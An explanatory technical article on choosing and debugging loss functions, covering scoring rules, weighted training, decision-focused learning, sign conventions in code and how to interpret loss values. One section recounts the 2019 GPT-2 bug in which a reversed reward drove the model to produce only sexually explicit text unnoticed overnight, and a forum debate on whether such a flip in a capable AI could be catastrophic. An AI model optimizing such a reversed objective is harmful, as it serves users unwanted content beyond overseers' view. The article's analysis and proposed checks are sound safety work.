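The Brier score and log loss are both proper, so propriety does not settle which to use. They differ in how heavily they count errors, especially for rare events. Reporting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% raises the expected Brier score by the same amount as reporting 50.9% when the true chance is 50%, but the first error raises expected log loss about 87 times as much as the second. A model that can match every true probability will have the lowest possible expected score on both losses, but if it can't, the loss it is trained on determines which probabilities it estimates less accurately.

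A forecast of the true probabilities is useful because people with different utilities can all act on it. The doctor, who treats above a 1 in 13 chance of illness, could use the same forecasts as a colleague who worries more about side effects and treats only above 1 in 5.

### When counting mistakes is the real aim

Sometimes the designer wants only a verdict, such as "ill" or "well", and cares about how many verdicts are wrong. This is measured by 0–1 loss, which is poor for training. Most training procedures use some form of *gradient descent*, which uses the slope of the loss to find the direction in which to move the parameters. A tiny change in a parameter almost never changes a verdict, so the slope is almost always zero and gives no direction to move in, even when many verdicts are wrong.

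Finding the model that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample is computationally intractable for many kinds of model (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006, *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*). The usual remedy is a *surrogate loss*, a function that is easier to minimize and stands in for the loss that matters.

A classifier can diagnose patients by computing a score for each one and returning "ill" if the score is positive and "well" if it is negative. The *margin* is the score for an ill patient and the negated score for a well one, so a negative margin means a mistake. Three popular surrogate losses depend only on the margin $m$. The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-m)$, the exponential loss is $e^{-m}$, and the logistic loss is $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$, which is log loss in different units.

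| Margin | 0–1 loss | Hinge | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 2.72 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

All three surrogate losses slope downward at a margin of −1, so gradient descent can move a wrong classification toward the right one. They are also *convex*, meaning a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. If the score is linear in the parameters, the average surrogate loss is also convex in them, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum higher than the global one.

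Whether a low surrogate loss also means few mistakes depends on a condition that Bartlett and colleagues call *classification calibration*. Take a group of patients who look identical to the model, 70% of whom are ill. Under the exponential loss, the best score for this group is about 0.42, with an expected loss of 0.917, while any score that is zero or negative has an expected loss of at least 1. The exponential loss is calibrated because, for any share of ill patients other than 50%, a score of zero or on the wrong side of zero has a higher expected loss than the best score. The function $\max(0, -m)$ is convex and is zero for every correct verdict, but it isn't calibrated. A model can reach the lowest possible loss on it by giving every patient a score of zero, which doesn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

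For calibrated losses, Bartlett and colleagues prove an upper bound on a model's avoidable mistakes, based on how far its expected surrogate loss is above the minimum. Let $\theta$ be the model's error rate minus the lowest possible error rate. With exponential loss, the expected surrogate loss must exceed its minimum by at least $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$. A model within 0.02 of that minimum could therefore still have an error rate up to 20 percentage points higher than necessary. Reducing the gap by a factor of 100, to 0.0002, lowers the limit by a factor of 10, to 2 points.

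Zhong (2025) proves in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral dissertation at New York University, that smooth surrogates like the exponential loss all have a square-root rate near zero. The hinge loss does not have this rate because it has a corner. By the same calculation as for the exponential loss, a hinge loss within 0.02 of its minimum limits avoidable mistakes to 2 percentage points. But the best hinge score is 1 whether 51% or 99% of a group is ill, so it identifies the more likely outcome without giving a probability. The doctor who treats patients above a 7.7% chance of illness therefore cannot use it. A model trained on logistic loss can supply both the more likely outcome and its probability, since its best score is the logarithm of the odds of illness.

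These guarantees compare a model with the best conceivable rule. Real models come from a restricted class, and minimizing a calibrated surrogate over that class can select a model that makes more mistakes than another in the class. Suppose a model's score is $w$ times a single blood measurement, with no constant term. Three ill patients have a measurement of 1 and one healthy patient has a measurement of 10. Any positive $w$ labels everyone ill and makes one mistake, while any negative $w$ labels everyone well and makes three. All three surrogates are lowest at a negative $w$, because a positive one gives the healthy patient a large negative margin. The hinge loss, for example, totals 3.3 at $w = -0.1$ and more than 4 at every positive $w$. With a constant term in the score, the model could classify all four patients correctly, and the conflict would disappear.

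Zhong argues that the older theory is not relevant to restricted classes, and derives bounds that compare a model with the best one in its own class. The bounds hold for linear models and neural networks with one hidden layer, among others, and for models that haven't fully reached the minimum. They contain an extra term, the *minimizability gap*, which reflects how much the class loses because it must use one setting of the parameters for all inputs. In the example with four patients, that gap is large, so the bound guarantees little. For classifiers that must withstand small malicious changes to their inputs, Zhong shows that, under mild assumptions, the usual convex surrogates have no useful bound. The practical lesson is to train on the surrogate but count the mistakes on data that the model has not trained on.

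### Building the user's utility into training

Some mistakes are usually worse than others, and engineers often weight the training loss to match. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they give pneumonia cases 99 times the weight. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning behind this practice, which it calls the "aligned learning premise", and found that the premise failed. The premise is that training on the human's objective produces better results by that objective, because the objective then influences what the model learns.

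Autor and colleagues separate *learning* from *choosing*. Learning means extracting from an X-ray how likely each disease is, and choosing means turning those probabilities into an answer that suits the user. Choosing plainly requires the user's utility, but the premise requires that utility to help with learning as well. The split is a way of analyzing the model, and they stress that a network need not work in two steps.

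For log loss with a weight $w_y$ on each class $y$, the best report for someone whose true probabilities are $q_y$ is

$$p_y = \frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_k w_k\,q_k}.$$

With weights of 99 to 1, weighted log loss turns a 5% chance of pneumonia into a predicted probability of 99 × 0.05 / (99 × 0.05 + 0.95), or 84%, and a 1% chance into 50%. It is therefore not a proper scoring rule, but the distortion is predictable. Choosing the class with the highest predicted probability means diagnosing pneumonia whenever its true chance is above 1%, which is the right threshold for this user. Dividing each predicted probability by its class's weight and rescaling them to sum to 1 recovers the original 5%.

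The doctor's weights of 12 to 1 work the same way. A 10% chance of illness becomes 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.9), or 57%, so the doctor should treat the patient.

Autor and colleagues also cover utilities that aren't simple weights. For these, the best report for each action is its expected utility divided by the sum of all the actions' expected utilities. In the doctor's original table, the expected utilities of 91.5 and 90 give a report of 50.4% for treating. Adding 1,000 to every entry leaves the doctor's preferences unchanged, but the report falls to 50.03%. The action with the higher report is still the right one, but the reports now barely change with the patient's condition. A training loss built this way therefore depends on the utility's arbitrary zero point.

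Heavy weights also push the reported probabilities closer together, and Autor and colleagues argue that this is what damages learning. A 50% chance of pneumonia is reported as 99%, and an 80% chance as 99.7%. Telling these patients apart hardly changes the reports, so it hardly lowers the loss.

The size of the effect depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that half of patients are ill, and that a model learns to split them into two equal groups, one with a 30% chance of illness and the other with a 70% chance. This lowers the expected log loss by 0.082. With weights of 99 to 1, it lowers the weighted loss by only 0.0034, about 4% as much. Both figures use the scaling from the experiments, under which a model that always reports the overall rate has the same expected loss with and without weights. Suppose instead that 1% of patients are ill, and that the model learns to split them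 into two equal groups, one with no risk and the other with a 2% risk. The loss then falls by 0.0070 without weights and by 0.0053 with them, about three-quarters as much. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights can even strengthen the pressure to learn at extreme probabilities.

### The experiments

Autor and colleagues compared two procedures. In *weighted training*, they trained the network on the weighted log loss. In *ex post weighting*, they trained it on ordinary log loss and then converted its reports with the formula above. They judged both procedures by the weighted loss on test data, the quantity weighted training is designed to reduce.

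The first set of tests used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with a single disease or "no finding", and a 121-layer neural network. In each of four tests, one disease had 99 times the weight of any other class. These diseases ranged from pneumonia, with 0.3% of the training data, to infiltration, a cloudy area in the lung, with 10.5%. In a fifth test, each class had a weight inversely proportional to its frequency. The second set used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and a transformer network pretrained on other images. The heavily weighted classes were cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100, the hardest class in each collection. Each procedure ran five times in every test.

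The table gives averages over the five runs. "Utility" is the human's own measure, which counts correct verdicts by weight, so higher is better.

| Emphasized class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
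| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| X-rays, inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had a lower average loss than weighted training in all seven tests. In every test except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The loss was 7% lower for pneumonia and 27% lower for cats.

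The gains in utility were much smaller. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia, by 0.1% for cats, and not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration. A verdict changes only when the reported probability crosses a threshold, so better probabilities often don't change it. These results are good evidence that weighted training isn't needed, but weaker evidence that it does much harm to users who see only the verdict. The loss and utility figures also come from the best point of each run, chosen on the test data, so they make both procedures look better than they are. For pneumonia, at least, ex post weighting had the lower average loss after every pass through the training data.

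It is less certain why the unweighted network won. Autor and colleagues consider an older statistical explanation, that weights make estimates less precise when all observations are equally reliable. They object that the unweighted network should then win even without conversion, and it did not. This objection isn't decisive, because unconverted reports estimate a different quantity from the one that minimizes the weighted loss, so they would score badly even if the probabilities behind them were more precise. With 99 times the weight on 0.3% of the images, a few X-rays have a large influence on the network. Noisier estimates and weaker pressure to learn would produce the same pattern, and the experiments don't separate them.

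The practical recommendation does not depend on the explanation. Earlier researchers had debated whether to include costs when training the model or when making decisions, and some concluded that it made little difference. Autor and colleagues say they are the first to show that including costs in training can give worse results even when measured by the weighted loss. They report that earlier work on pneumonia with only two classes found a small effect in the same direction.

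### The case for training on the cost of decisions

Operations researchers often predict unknown quantities, such as travel times, and feed the predictions into a program that finds the cheapest plan. *Decision-focused learning* trains the prediction model on the cost of the resulting plans instead of the accuracy of the predictions.

A driver can choose a motorway, which always takes 10 minutes, or a back road that gets slower in the rain. At rain levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, all equally common, the back road takes 8, 8, 12 and 40 minutes. A model must use a straight line to predict the back road's time from the rain level.

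| Rain level | Back road, true time | Least-squares line, $2+10x$ | Another line, $1+8x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| 3 | 40 | 32 | 25 |

The least-squares line has an average squared error of 54, the lowest of any straight line, compared with 75 for the other line. But at rain level 1 the least-squares line predicts 12 minutes and sends the driver to the motorway, which wastes 2 minutes. The other line leads to the faster road at every rain level. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) introduces the subject with a similar choice between two routes, where the line with the better fit switches routes at a feature value of 4, although the right place to switch is near 1.

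Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, made this idea into a general loss. If $c$ is the list of true costs, $\hat c$ the list of predicted costs, and $w^*(\hat c)$ the plan that would be cheapest if the predictions were right, then the decision loss is

$$c \cdot w^*(\hat c) - c \cdot w^*(c).$$

Elmachtoub and Grigas's decision loss is the regret of the chosen plan, and they show that 0–1 loss is a special case. Like 0–1 loss, it is hard to train on, because predictions can change slightly without changing the plan, and then the plan changes abruptly. They therefore derive a convex surrogate called SPO+, which is never below the decision loss and reduces to the hinge loss when the decision loss reduces to 0–1 loss.

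In the driving example at rain level 1, SPO+ is zero if the prediction for the back road is 9 minutes or less, and rises by 2 for each minute above that. The least-squares prediction of 12 minutes therefore has an SPO+ loss of 6, and gradient descent would lower the prediction. The line $1+8x$ has zero SPO+ loss at all four rain levels.

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested linear models on simulated journeys across a grid with 40 road segments, running 50 simulations for each combination of settings. The true travel times were a polynomial function of five features, and the degree of the polynomial controlled how badly a linear model would fit. When the degree was 1 or 2, SPO+ and least squares led to routes with similar travel times, and least squares was slightly better when the data were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally did best. A random forest, a flexible model that can fit curves,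 matched SPO+ with 5,000 training examples but usually did worse with fewer. Results were similar for simulated investment portfolios, although the relationship had to be further from linear before SPO+ did better.

A decision loss helps in these cases because the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth. Every setting leaves some error, and training on the decision loss favors settings whose errors don't change the plan. If the model could match all four travel times exactly, fitting it by least squares would lead to the right road every time.

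Training on the decision loss has a drawback when the model can match the truth because, as Liu explains, this loss filters out much of the information in the data. If the back road takes 40 minutes, any prediction above 10 has zero decision loss, so the model learns nothing further about heavy rain from that example. Squared error still measures how far the prediction is from 40. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Hu and colleagues that plain squared error can learn faster for a well-specified model, which suggests that decision-focused methods are useful mainly under misspecification.

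*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to fit a probability model. One is ordinary maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing log loss. The other chooses the model's parameters to minimize the loss from the resulting decisions. This second method is less likely to have a large regret if the model is misspecified by enough, but maximum likelihood can be safer if the model is exactly or nearly right.

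Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, add a third method, which uses no model and picks whichever decision had the lowest average cost in the past data. When the misspecification is small compared with the random error from limited data, maximum likelihood has the lowest regret and the method without a model has the highest. When the misspecification is comparatively large, the order reverses. Training on decision cost comes second in both cases. When the two errors are about equal, the best method depends on the details of the problem.

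Random error shrinks as data accumulate, typically by a factor of 10 for every hundredfold increase in data, but error from the model's form does not. An imperfect model may therefore do well enough with maximum likelihood when trained on a hundred records but need a decision loss when trained on a million.

The model with the lowest prediction error may not lead to the lowest-cost decisions in more complex problems either. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) compares two methods that plan transportation in the same cautious way, allowing for prediction errors, but only one of them trains on the cost of the resulting plans. That method's predictions were less accurate, but its decision loss was lower than the other method's or about equal. Its advantage was clearer in larger problems and when the true relationship was nonlinear.

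### What favors each choice

The two bodies of work are compatible, because neither shows that the other's method would fail on the problems it was tested on. The network in the X-ray experiments has 121 layers, so the form of the model was probably a smaller obstacle than the quality of the images and the shortage of pneumonia cases, whereas the simulated journeys used straight lines to predict steep curves. The losses also differ, since Autor and colleagues put weights on a loss for probabilities, while Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced a loss for predictions with the regret of the plan.

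For a flexible classifier, the better default is to train on a proper scoring rule and apply the utility function afterward. The designer can then change the utility function without retraining, and several users can share one model. This works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate near the threshold at which each user acts. For someone who acts when the chance of pneumonia reaches 1%, a model that predicts 0.5% for patients whose true chance is 2% is dangerous, even if its predictions between 20% and 80% are excellent.

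It also requires the model's output to include everything the utility depends on. A shopkeeper with only a forecast of 4 umbrellas, the mean of 1, 2 and 9, cannot work out that the best stock is 9. The shopkeeper needs a forecast of the whole distribution of demand, or a model trained on the actual costs of overstocking and missed sales. An accurate mean is enough for the driver to choose the faster road, because the utility of a route depends directly on travel time.

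Training on the loss from decisions makes more sense when the model has to be simple, the decision is fixed in advance, and there are enough data to show that the model's errors are systematic. The resulting predictions may be useless for anything else. The line $1+8x$ predicts that a dry 8-minute drive will take 1 minute. If roadworks lengthen the motorway trip to 30 minutes, a driver who relies on this line will take the back road in the heaviest rain and lose 10 minutes, while the least-squares line now leads to the faster road at every rain level. Elmachtoub and Grigas mention combining the two losses to avoid such strange predictions.

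A designer who is unsure can use the utility to choose among trained models without using it to compute gradients. In the journey experiments with smaller training sets, Elmachtoub and Grigas trained each linear method with ten different penalties on large parameters and kept the version with the lowest decision loss on separate data, even for the models trained on squared error. A designer can use the same comparison to choose between a model trained on a proper loss and one trained on decision loss, as long as the final measurement is made on data not used for training or selection.

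## Getting the sign right in code

Once a designer has chosen a loss, the program has to minimize it. Sign errors are easy to make because parts of the same program often follow opposite conventions. They are also easy to miss because a program with a reversed sign can finish without an error message and return one of the worst models it could have found.

### Conventions that collide

The optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the parameters, normally minimizes. According to *SGD*, the gradient descent documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the optimizer moves parameters against the slope of whatever function it receives. Setting `maximize=True` reverses the direction, but the default is `False`.

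In reinforcement learning, a programmer who keeps that default has to put a minus sign in front of the reward. In the simplest method, the loss for an action is minus its reward times the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the action it takes earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, one step on this loss raises that action's probability from 50% to 62%. Without the minus sign, the same step lowers it to 38%.

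Libraries for comparing finished models often use the opposite convention. According to *Metrics and scoring*, in scikit-learn's user guide, the library's "scorers" always treat higher values as better, so the scorer for mean squared error reverses its sign and is named `neg_mean_squared_error`. The library's plain functions keep the original sign. Higher is better for functions whose names end in `_score`, and lower is better for those ending in `_error`, `_loss` or `_deviance`.

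A programmer can turn any of these functions into a scorer with `make_scorer`. By default, higher values count as better, according to scikit-learn's *make_scorer*, so anyone passing it a loss must add `greater_is_better=False`. The user guide gives the same instruction, but its table of examples omits the setting for two losses. One is the pinball loss, which scores forecasts of a percentile. The umbrella shop's costs are four times the pinball loss for the 75th percentile, so a search using the scorer from that example would select a stock of 2 umbrellas a day instead of 9, although stocking 2 costs more.

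Authors also disagree about proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the report version of an influential 2007 article, treat scores as rewards that a forecaster wants to maximize. In workshop slides from 2004, Gneiting had treated them as penalties. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, find both conventions in the literature but say most recent work uses penalties. The current Python library scoringrules also uses penalties, as explained in its *The theory of proper scoring rules*. Waghmare and Ziegel add that scores treated as penalties ought to be called loss functions, but that they cannot change the name.

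Meteorologists often also report a *skill score*, which is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. If the Brier score is 0.15 for the forecaster, 0.25 for the reference and 0 for a perfect forecast, the skill score is (0.15 − 0.25)/(0 − 0.25) = 0.4. Reversing the sign of every Brier score leaves the skill score at 0.4, so higher skill is better under both conventions. A report that uses Brier scores as penalties can therefore have a column where lower is better next to one where higher is better.

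### The reversed reward in GPT-2

A sign error at OpenAI in 2019 had a memorable result. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Human labelers compared four continuations at a time and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give each continuation a number $r$. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to raise

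$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the continuation, $\rho$ is the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a positive number. The average of the logarithm over the outputs of the model being trained is the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The second term therefore penalizes the model for drifting away from normal text. The labelers judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on this penalty to keep the text coherent. When they left it out of an experiment that used an automatic sentiment classifier instead of labelers, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

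A change to the code flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening passage, though its text remained fluent.

To see why, suppose that only four continuations are possible and that $\beta$ is 0.5:

| Continuation | Probability in original model | Reward $r$ |
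|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 30% | 1 |
| Neutral | 60% | 0 |
| Explicit | 10% | −2 |
| Gibberish | 1 in a billion | 0 |

The reward and the penalty can each have the right or the wrong sign, which gives four objectives:

| Objective | Output of the model that maximizes it |
|---|---|
| $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ (intended) | 79% cheerful, 21% neutral |
| $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | 89% explicit, 10% neutral, 1% cheerful |
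| $r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | all gibberish |
| $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | all gibberish |

In the first two rows, the best model's probabilities are the original ones multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ or $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to 1. Gibberish stays rare because its original probability is one in a billion. In the last two rows, the model gains by drifting, and the best model always produces the continuation with the highest value of $\pm r - \beta\log\rho$. That continuation is gibberish, which scores 10.4, while the best of the others scores 1.6 in the third row and 3.2 in the fourth.

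Reversing the sign of $R$ gives the fourth row, which explains why a single flip usually leads to gibberish. Flipping the penalty alone a second time restores its sign and gives the second row. Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty code, but this reading fits their account, in which the bug flipped both signs but the model stayed close to natural language. Flipping each term only once would have given the fourth row again.

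Gibberish has an even larger advantage with real text. GPT-2 builds text from 50,257 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and these continuations were 24 tokens long, so at least one possible continuation must have a probability of 1 in $50{,}257^{24}$ or less. Even with $\beta$ at 0.1, a reversed penalty would add at least 26 points to that continuation's reward, while rewards for ordinary text typically varied by about 1.

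For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted $\beta$ automatically, raising it by up to 2% at a time whenever the drift exceeded a target. A higher $\beta$ pulls the model back when the sign is correct, but if the sign is wrong, it rewards drift more, which causes more drift and raises $\beta$ again.

More careful labeling would not have helped, because the better the reward model predicts what people dislike, the more reliably a model trained on the reversed reward will produce it. The labelers could have helped by raising an alarm. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the authors were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. It suggests letting any labeler stop the training through a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord.

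The paper's notation also contains a sign error. Its formula for the reward model's "loss" is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeler's choice, with no minus sign. This is −1.39 for a model that rates all four options equally and 0 for a perfect one, so minimizing it would train the reward model to favor the options labelers rejected. The code presumably had the right sign, since labelers preferred the resulting text to the original model's 88% of the time.

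### Where a reversed objective leads

Many losses have a minimum but no maximum, so reversing the sign can make the loss grow without limit. Suppose the true value is 10 and a model predicts 13. Under squared error with a learning rate of 0.1, each step with the correct sign multiplies the error by 0.8, leaving about 0.00004 after 50 steps. With the sign reversed, each step multiplies the error by 1.2, and after 50 steps it is about 27,000. If training continues, the error eventually becomes too large for the computer to store, so this failure is at least hard to overlook.

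Log loss also has no upper limit, because it grows indefinitely as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event cannot exceed 1, so a forecaster who maximizes it by mistake settles on a forecast. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, the highest expected score is 0.7, for a forecast of 0 (certainty of no rain). Small steps that raise the expected score lead to that forecast only from a starting point below 0.7. From a starting point above 0.7, they lead to a forecast of 1 (certainty of rain), where the expected score is only 0.3.

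A bounded utility function still has a definite best point when its sign is reversed, but that point is the worst outcome in the original table. With a 10% chance of illness, a program that minimized the doctor's expected utility would recommend no treatment, which gives an average utility of 90. If the program also had a perfect test, it would treat every healthy patient and no ill ones, and the average would fall to 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. With the correct sign, the same test would raise the average.

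After a sign error, whether training diverges depends on whether the function is bounded in the wrong direction, not on whether its author called it a loss or a utility. An unbounded utility can diverge just as squared error does. For GPT-2, the drift penalty gave the reversed reward a stable solution made of readable text.

The bug prompted an online forum discussion about whether a similar error in a far more capable AI system could cause something worse than human extinction. One participant replied that people would notice and switch the system off, as OpenAI had done. OpenAI's case only weakly supports this, since nobody noticed until the run was over. The same participant expected a system trained from scratch on a negated objective to learn nothing useful, and put the chance of it killing everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million. Another argued that reversing a goal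 leads to the worst outcome for people only if the original goal described their interests correctly, which is hard to achieve. Others thought that even one in a million was too high for a harm of that size, and that checking code more carefully would be an easy remedy.

Nobody in the discussion had data to support these probabilities. The argument about training from scratch is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to GPT-2, which could already write fluent English when the reward training began. Developers still commonly train language models on text first and apply reinforcement learning afterward, so a reversed reward can act on abilities the model already has. The argument about describing people's interests is stronger, because GPT-2's output was the worst only by the standard of one set of labeling instructions.

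### Checks before training

The simplest check is to score one known good output and one known bad output, using the final number that the optimizer or selection tool receives. In an example from the scikit-learn guide, the true labels are 0 and 1, and a classifier that predicts 0 both times has a custom loss of 0.69, which the scorer returns as −0.69. A perfect classifier would score 0, so the scorer ranks the two correctly. Without `greater_is_better=False`, the scores would be 0.69 and 0, and the worse classifier would rank higher.

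An objective with several terms needs a test for each term. In the GPT-2 example, comparing a cheerful continuation with an explicit one would expose a reversed reward but not a reversed penalty. Adding gibberish to the comparison does not help before training starts, because the new model is still identical to the original and the logarithm in the penalty is zero for every text. To test the penalty, the programmer has to alter a copy of the model, set the reward to zero, and confirm that training brings the copy back toward the original.

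Another check is to take one small training step and see which way the behavior moves. The programmer should measure the change with separate code, using something like the distance from the true value or the probability of a known good answer. The number given to the optimizer won't reveal a sign error, because a small enough step should lower it whether or not its sign is right. In the squared-error example, a correct step moves the prediction from 13 to 12.4 and the loss from 9 to 5.76. With the sign reversed, the prediction moves to 13.6, but the optimizer's number still falls, from −9 to −12.96. In reinforcement learning, one step based on a few samples may go the wrong way by chance, so this check needs a large batch.

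For some losses, a negative value means the sign is reversed. Squared error cannot be negative, and neither can log loss on a list of possible outcomes. But log loss can correctly be negative for a continuous quantity, because the forecast is then a probability density, which can exceed 1. For example, a density of 2 at the observed value gives a loss of −ln 2, or about −0.69.

Names that state a direction, such as `reward_to_maximize` and `penalty_to_minimize`, make a wrong sign easier to spot. A name like scikit-learn's `brier_score_loss` takes more thought because it contains both "score" and "loss", though lower values are better. It also helps to reverse the sign in only one place. If a programmer negates a loss inside a function and then passes that function to `make_scorer` with `greater_is_better=False`, the sign is reversed twice, and a hyperparameter search that uses this scorer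 will select the worst model.

A programmer can have a long training run save a few outputs at regular intervals, score them with separate code, and stop if they score worse than the untrained model's outputs. This check could have stopped OpenAI's run while the researchers were asleep.

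## Reading a loss value

When the sign is correct, a lower loss is better, but a single value such as 0.52 isn't enough to tell whether a model is good. That depends partly on the lowest achievable loss, which is often above zero.

### The floor under cross-entropy

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A forecaster who knows this and reports 90% before every toss still has a positive log loss. The loss is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 for heads and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 for tails, so the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 *bits*, the unit for base-2 logarithms. A forecaster who reports 80% averages 0.522 bits. No report has a lower average than 0.469 bits for this coin, because log loss is a proper scoring rule.

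If $q_i$ is the true probability of each result and $p_i$ is the reported one, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i + \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The first part is the *entropy* of the data, which depends only on the coin. The second part is the forecaster's excess, a KL divergence like the drift penalty in the GPT-2 experiment. It is zero only when the forecast is perfect. For the report of 80%, the excess is 0.522 − 0.469 = 0.053 bits.

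A perfect forecaster of a fair coin has an average loss of 1 bit, almost twice that of the person who wrongly reports 80% for the biased coin, because a fair coin is harder to predict. Randomness also sets a minimum for other losses. If a thermometer's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, a weather model's expected squared error against its readings is at least 0.25, even if the model predicts the true temperature exactly.

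On a small sample, the measured loss can be below the floor. Ten tosses of the biased coin all land heads about 35% of the time, and a forecaster who gave heads a 99% probability would then average 0.014 bits per toss. Over many tosses, the same forecaster would average 0.677 bits. A model that has memorized its training examples can also have a loss below the floor on them, so engineers also measure the loss on *held-out* data, which was not used in training.

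Nobody knows the entropy of English text or of computer code. This entropy is the lowest average loss any model could reach, so a model's average loss on a large held-out sample gives an upper estimate of it. The loss gives no lower estimate, so a language model with a loss of 0.76 may be close to the entropy or far above it.

### Different units, tokenizers and texts

Most machine-learning software uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in *nats*. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the biased coin's floor of 0.469 bits is 0.325 nats.

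Language models predict tokens, so their loss is computed for each token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of "I really like chocolate", where the loss on the last word depends on the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after reading the first three words. The average loss over all the tokens in a text is the cross-entropy, also called *log-perplexity*. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to that average.

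Suppose two models each give the same program a total loss of 200 nats. The first model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, produces 250 tokens, and the second's produces 200. The average losses are 0.80 and 1.00 nats per token, although both models gave the whole program the same probability. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by multiplying the second model's average loss by its own token count, which recovers the total of 200 nats, and then dividing by a token count common to both models. If the common count is the first model's 250 tokens, the second model's loss is also 0.80.

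The correction is not quite complete, because a tokenizer could split the same text in several ways, and a model's full probability for the text is the sum over all of them, which takes a lot of computation to calculate. More importantly, no correction for tokens makes losses on different texts comparable, because boilerplate code is easier to predict than poetry, just as the biased coin is easier to predict than the fair one.

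### Losses below zero

Log loss can be negative for a continuous quantity because a probability density can exceed 1. For example, if the forecast of a length is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at its center is 3.99, and the loss there is −ln 3.99 = −1.38.

The sign of this number depends on the unit of length. If the 0.1 is in meters, the same forecast in centimeters has a standard deviation of 10 and a central density of 0.0399, which gives a loss of 3.22. Changing the unit adds ln 100 = 4.61 to every forecaster's loss, so the differences between forecasters stay the same. In meters, the lowest possible average loss is −0.88, which a forecaster achieves by reporting the true curve.

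A model can also push its training loss toward minus infinity by putting an ever narrower spike of probability density on each length in its training data, even as it gets worse at predicting new lengths.

### Two methods that watch for a loss that is too low

For some estimates, a negative value is a sign of trouble. Suppose that a clinic has files on patients with a confirmed illness and a larger set of files on patients whom nobody has diagnosed. It knows that 40% of all patients are ill, and wants to train a classifier without any confirmed healthy cases. Let $L$ be the average loss from calling every patient in a group "well". The undiagnosed patients are a mixture of ill and healthy ones, so the healthy group's contribution to the expected loss is

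$$0.6\,L_{\text{healthy}} = L_{\text{undiagnosed}} - 0.4\,L_{\text{ill}}.$$

The clinic can estimate both terms on the right. This works for a classifier fixed in advance, but a flexible network can memorize which set each file came from. If it labels every undiagnosed patient "well" with near certainty, the first term is about 0. If it also gives each confirmed patient such a low probability of being well that the loss is 5, the estimate is 0 − 0.4 × 5 = −2. The true quantity cannot be negative, so the network has overfitted.

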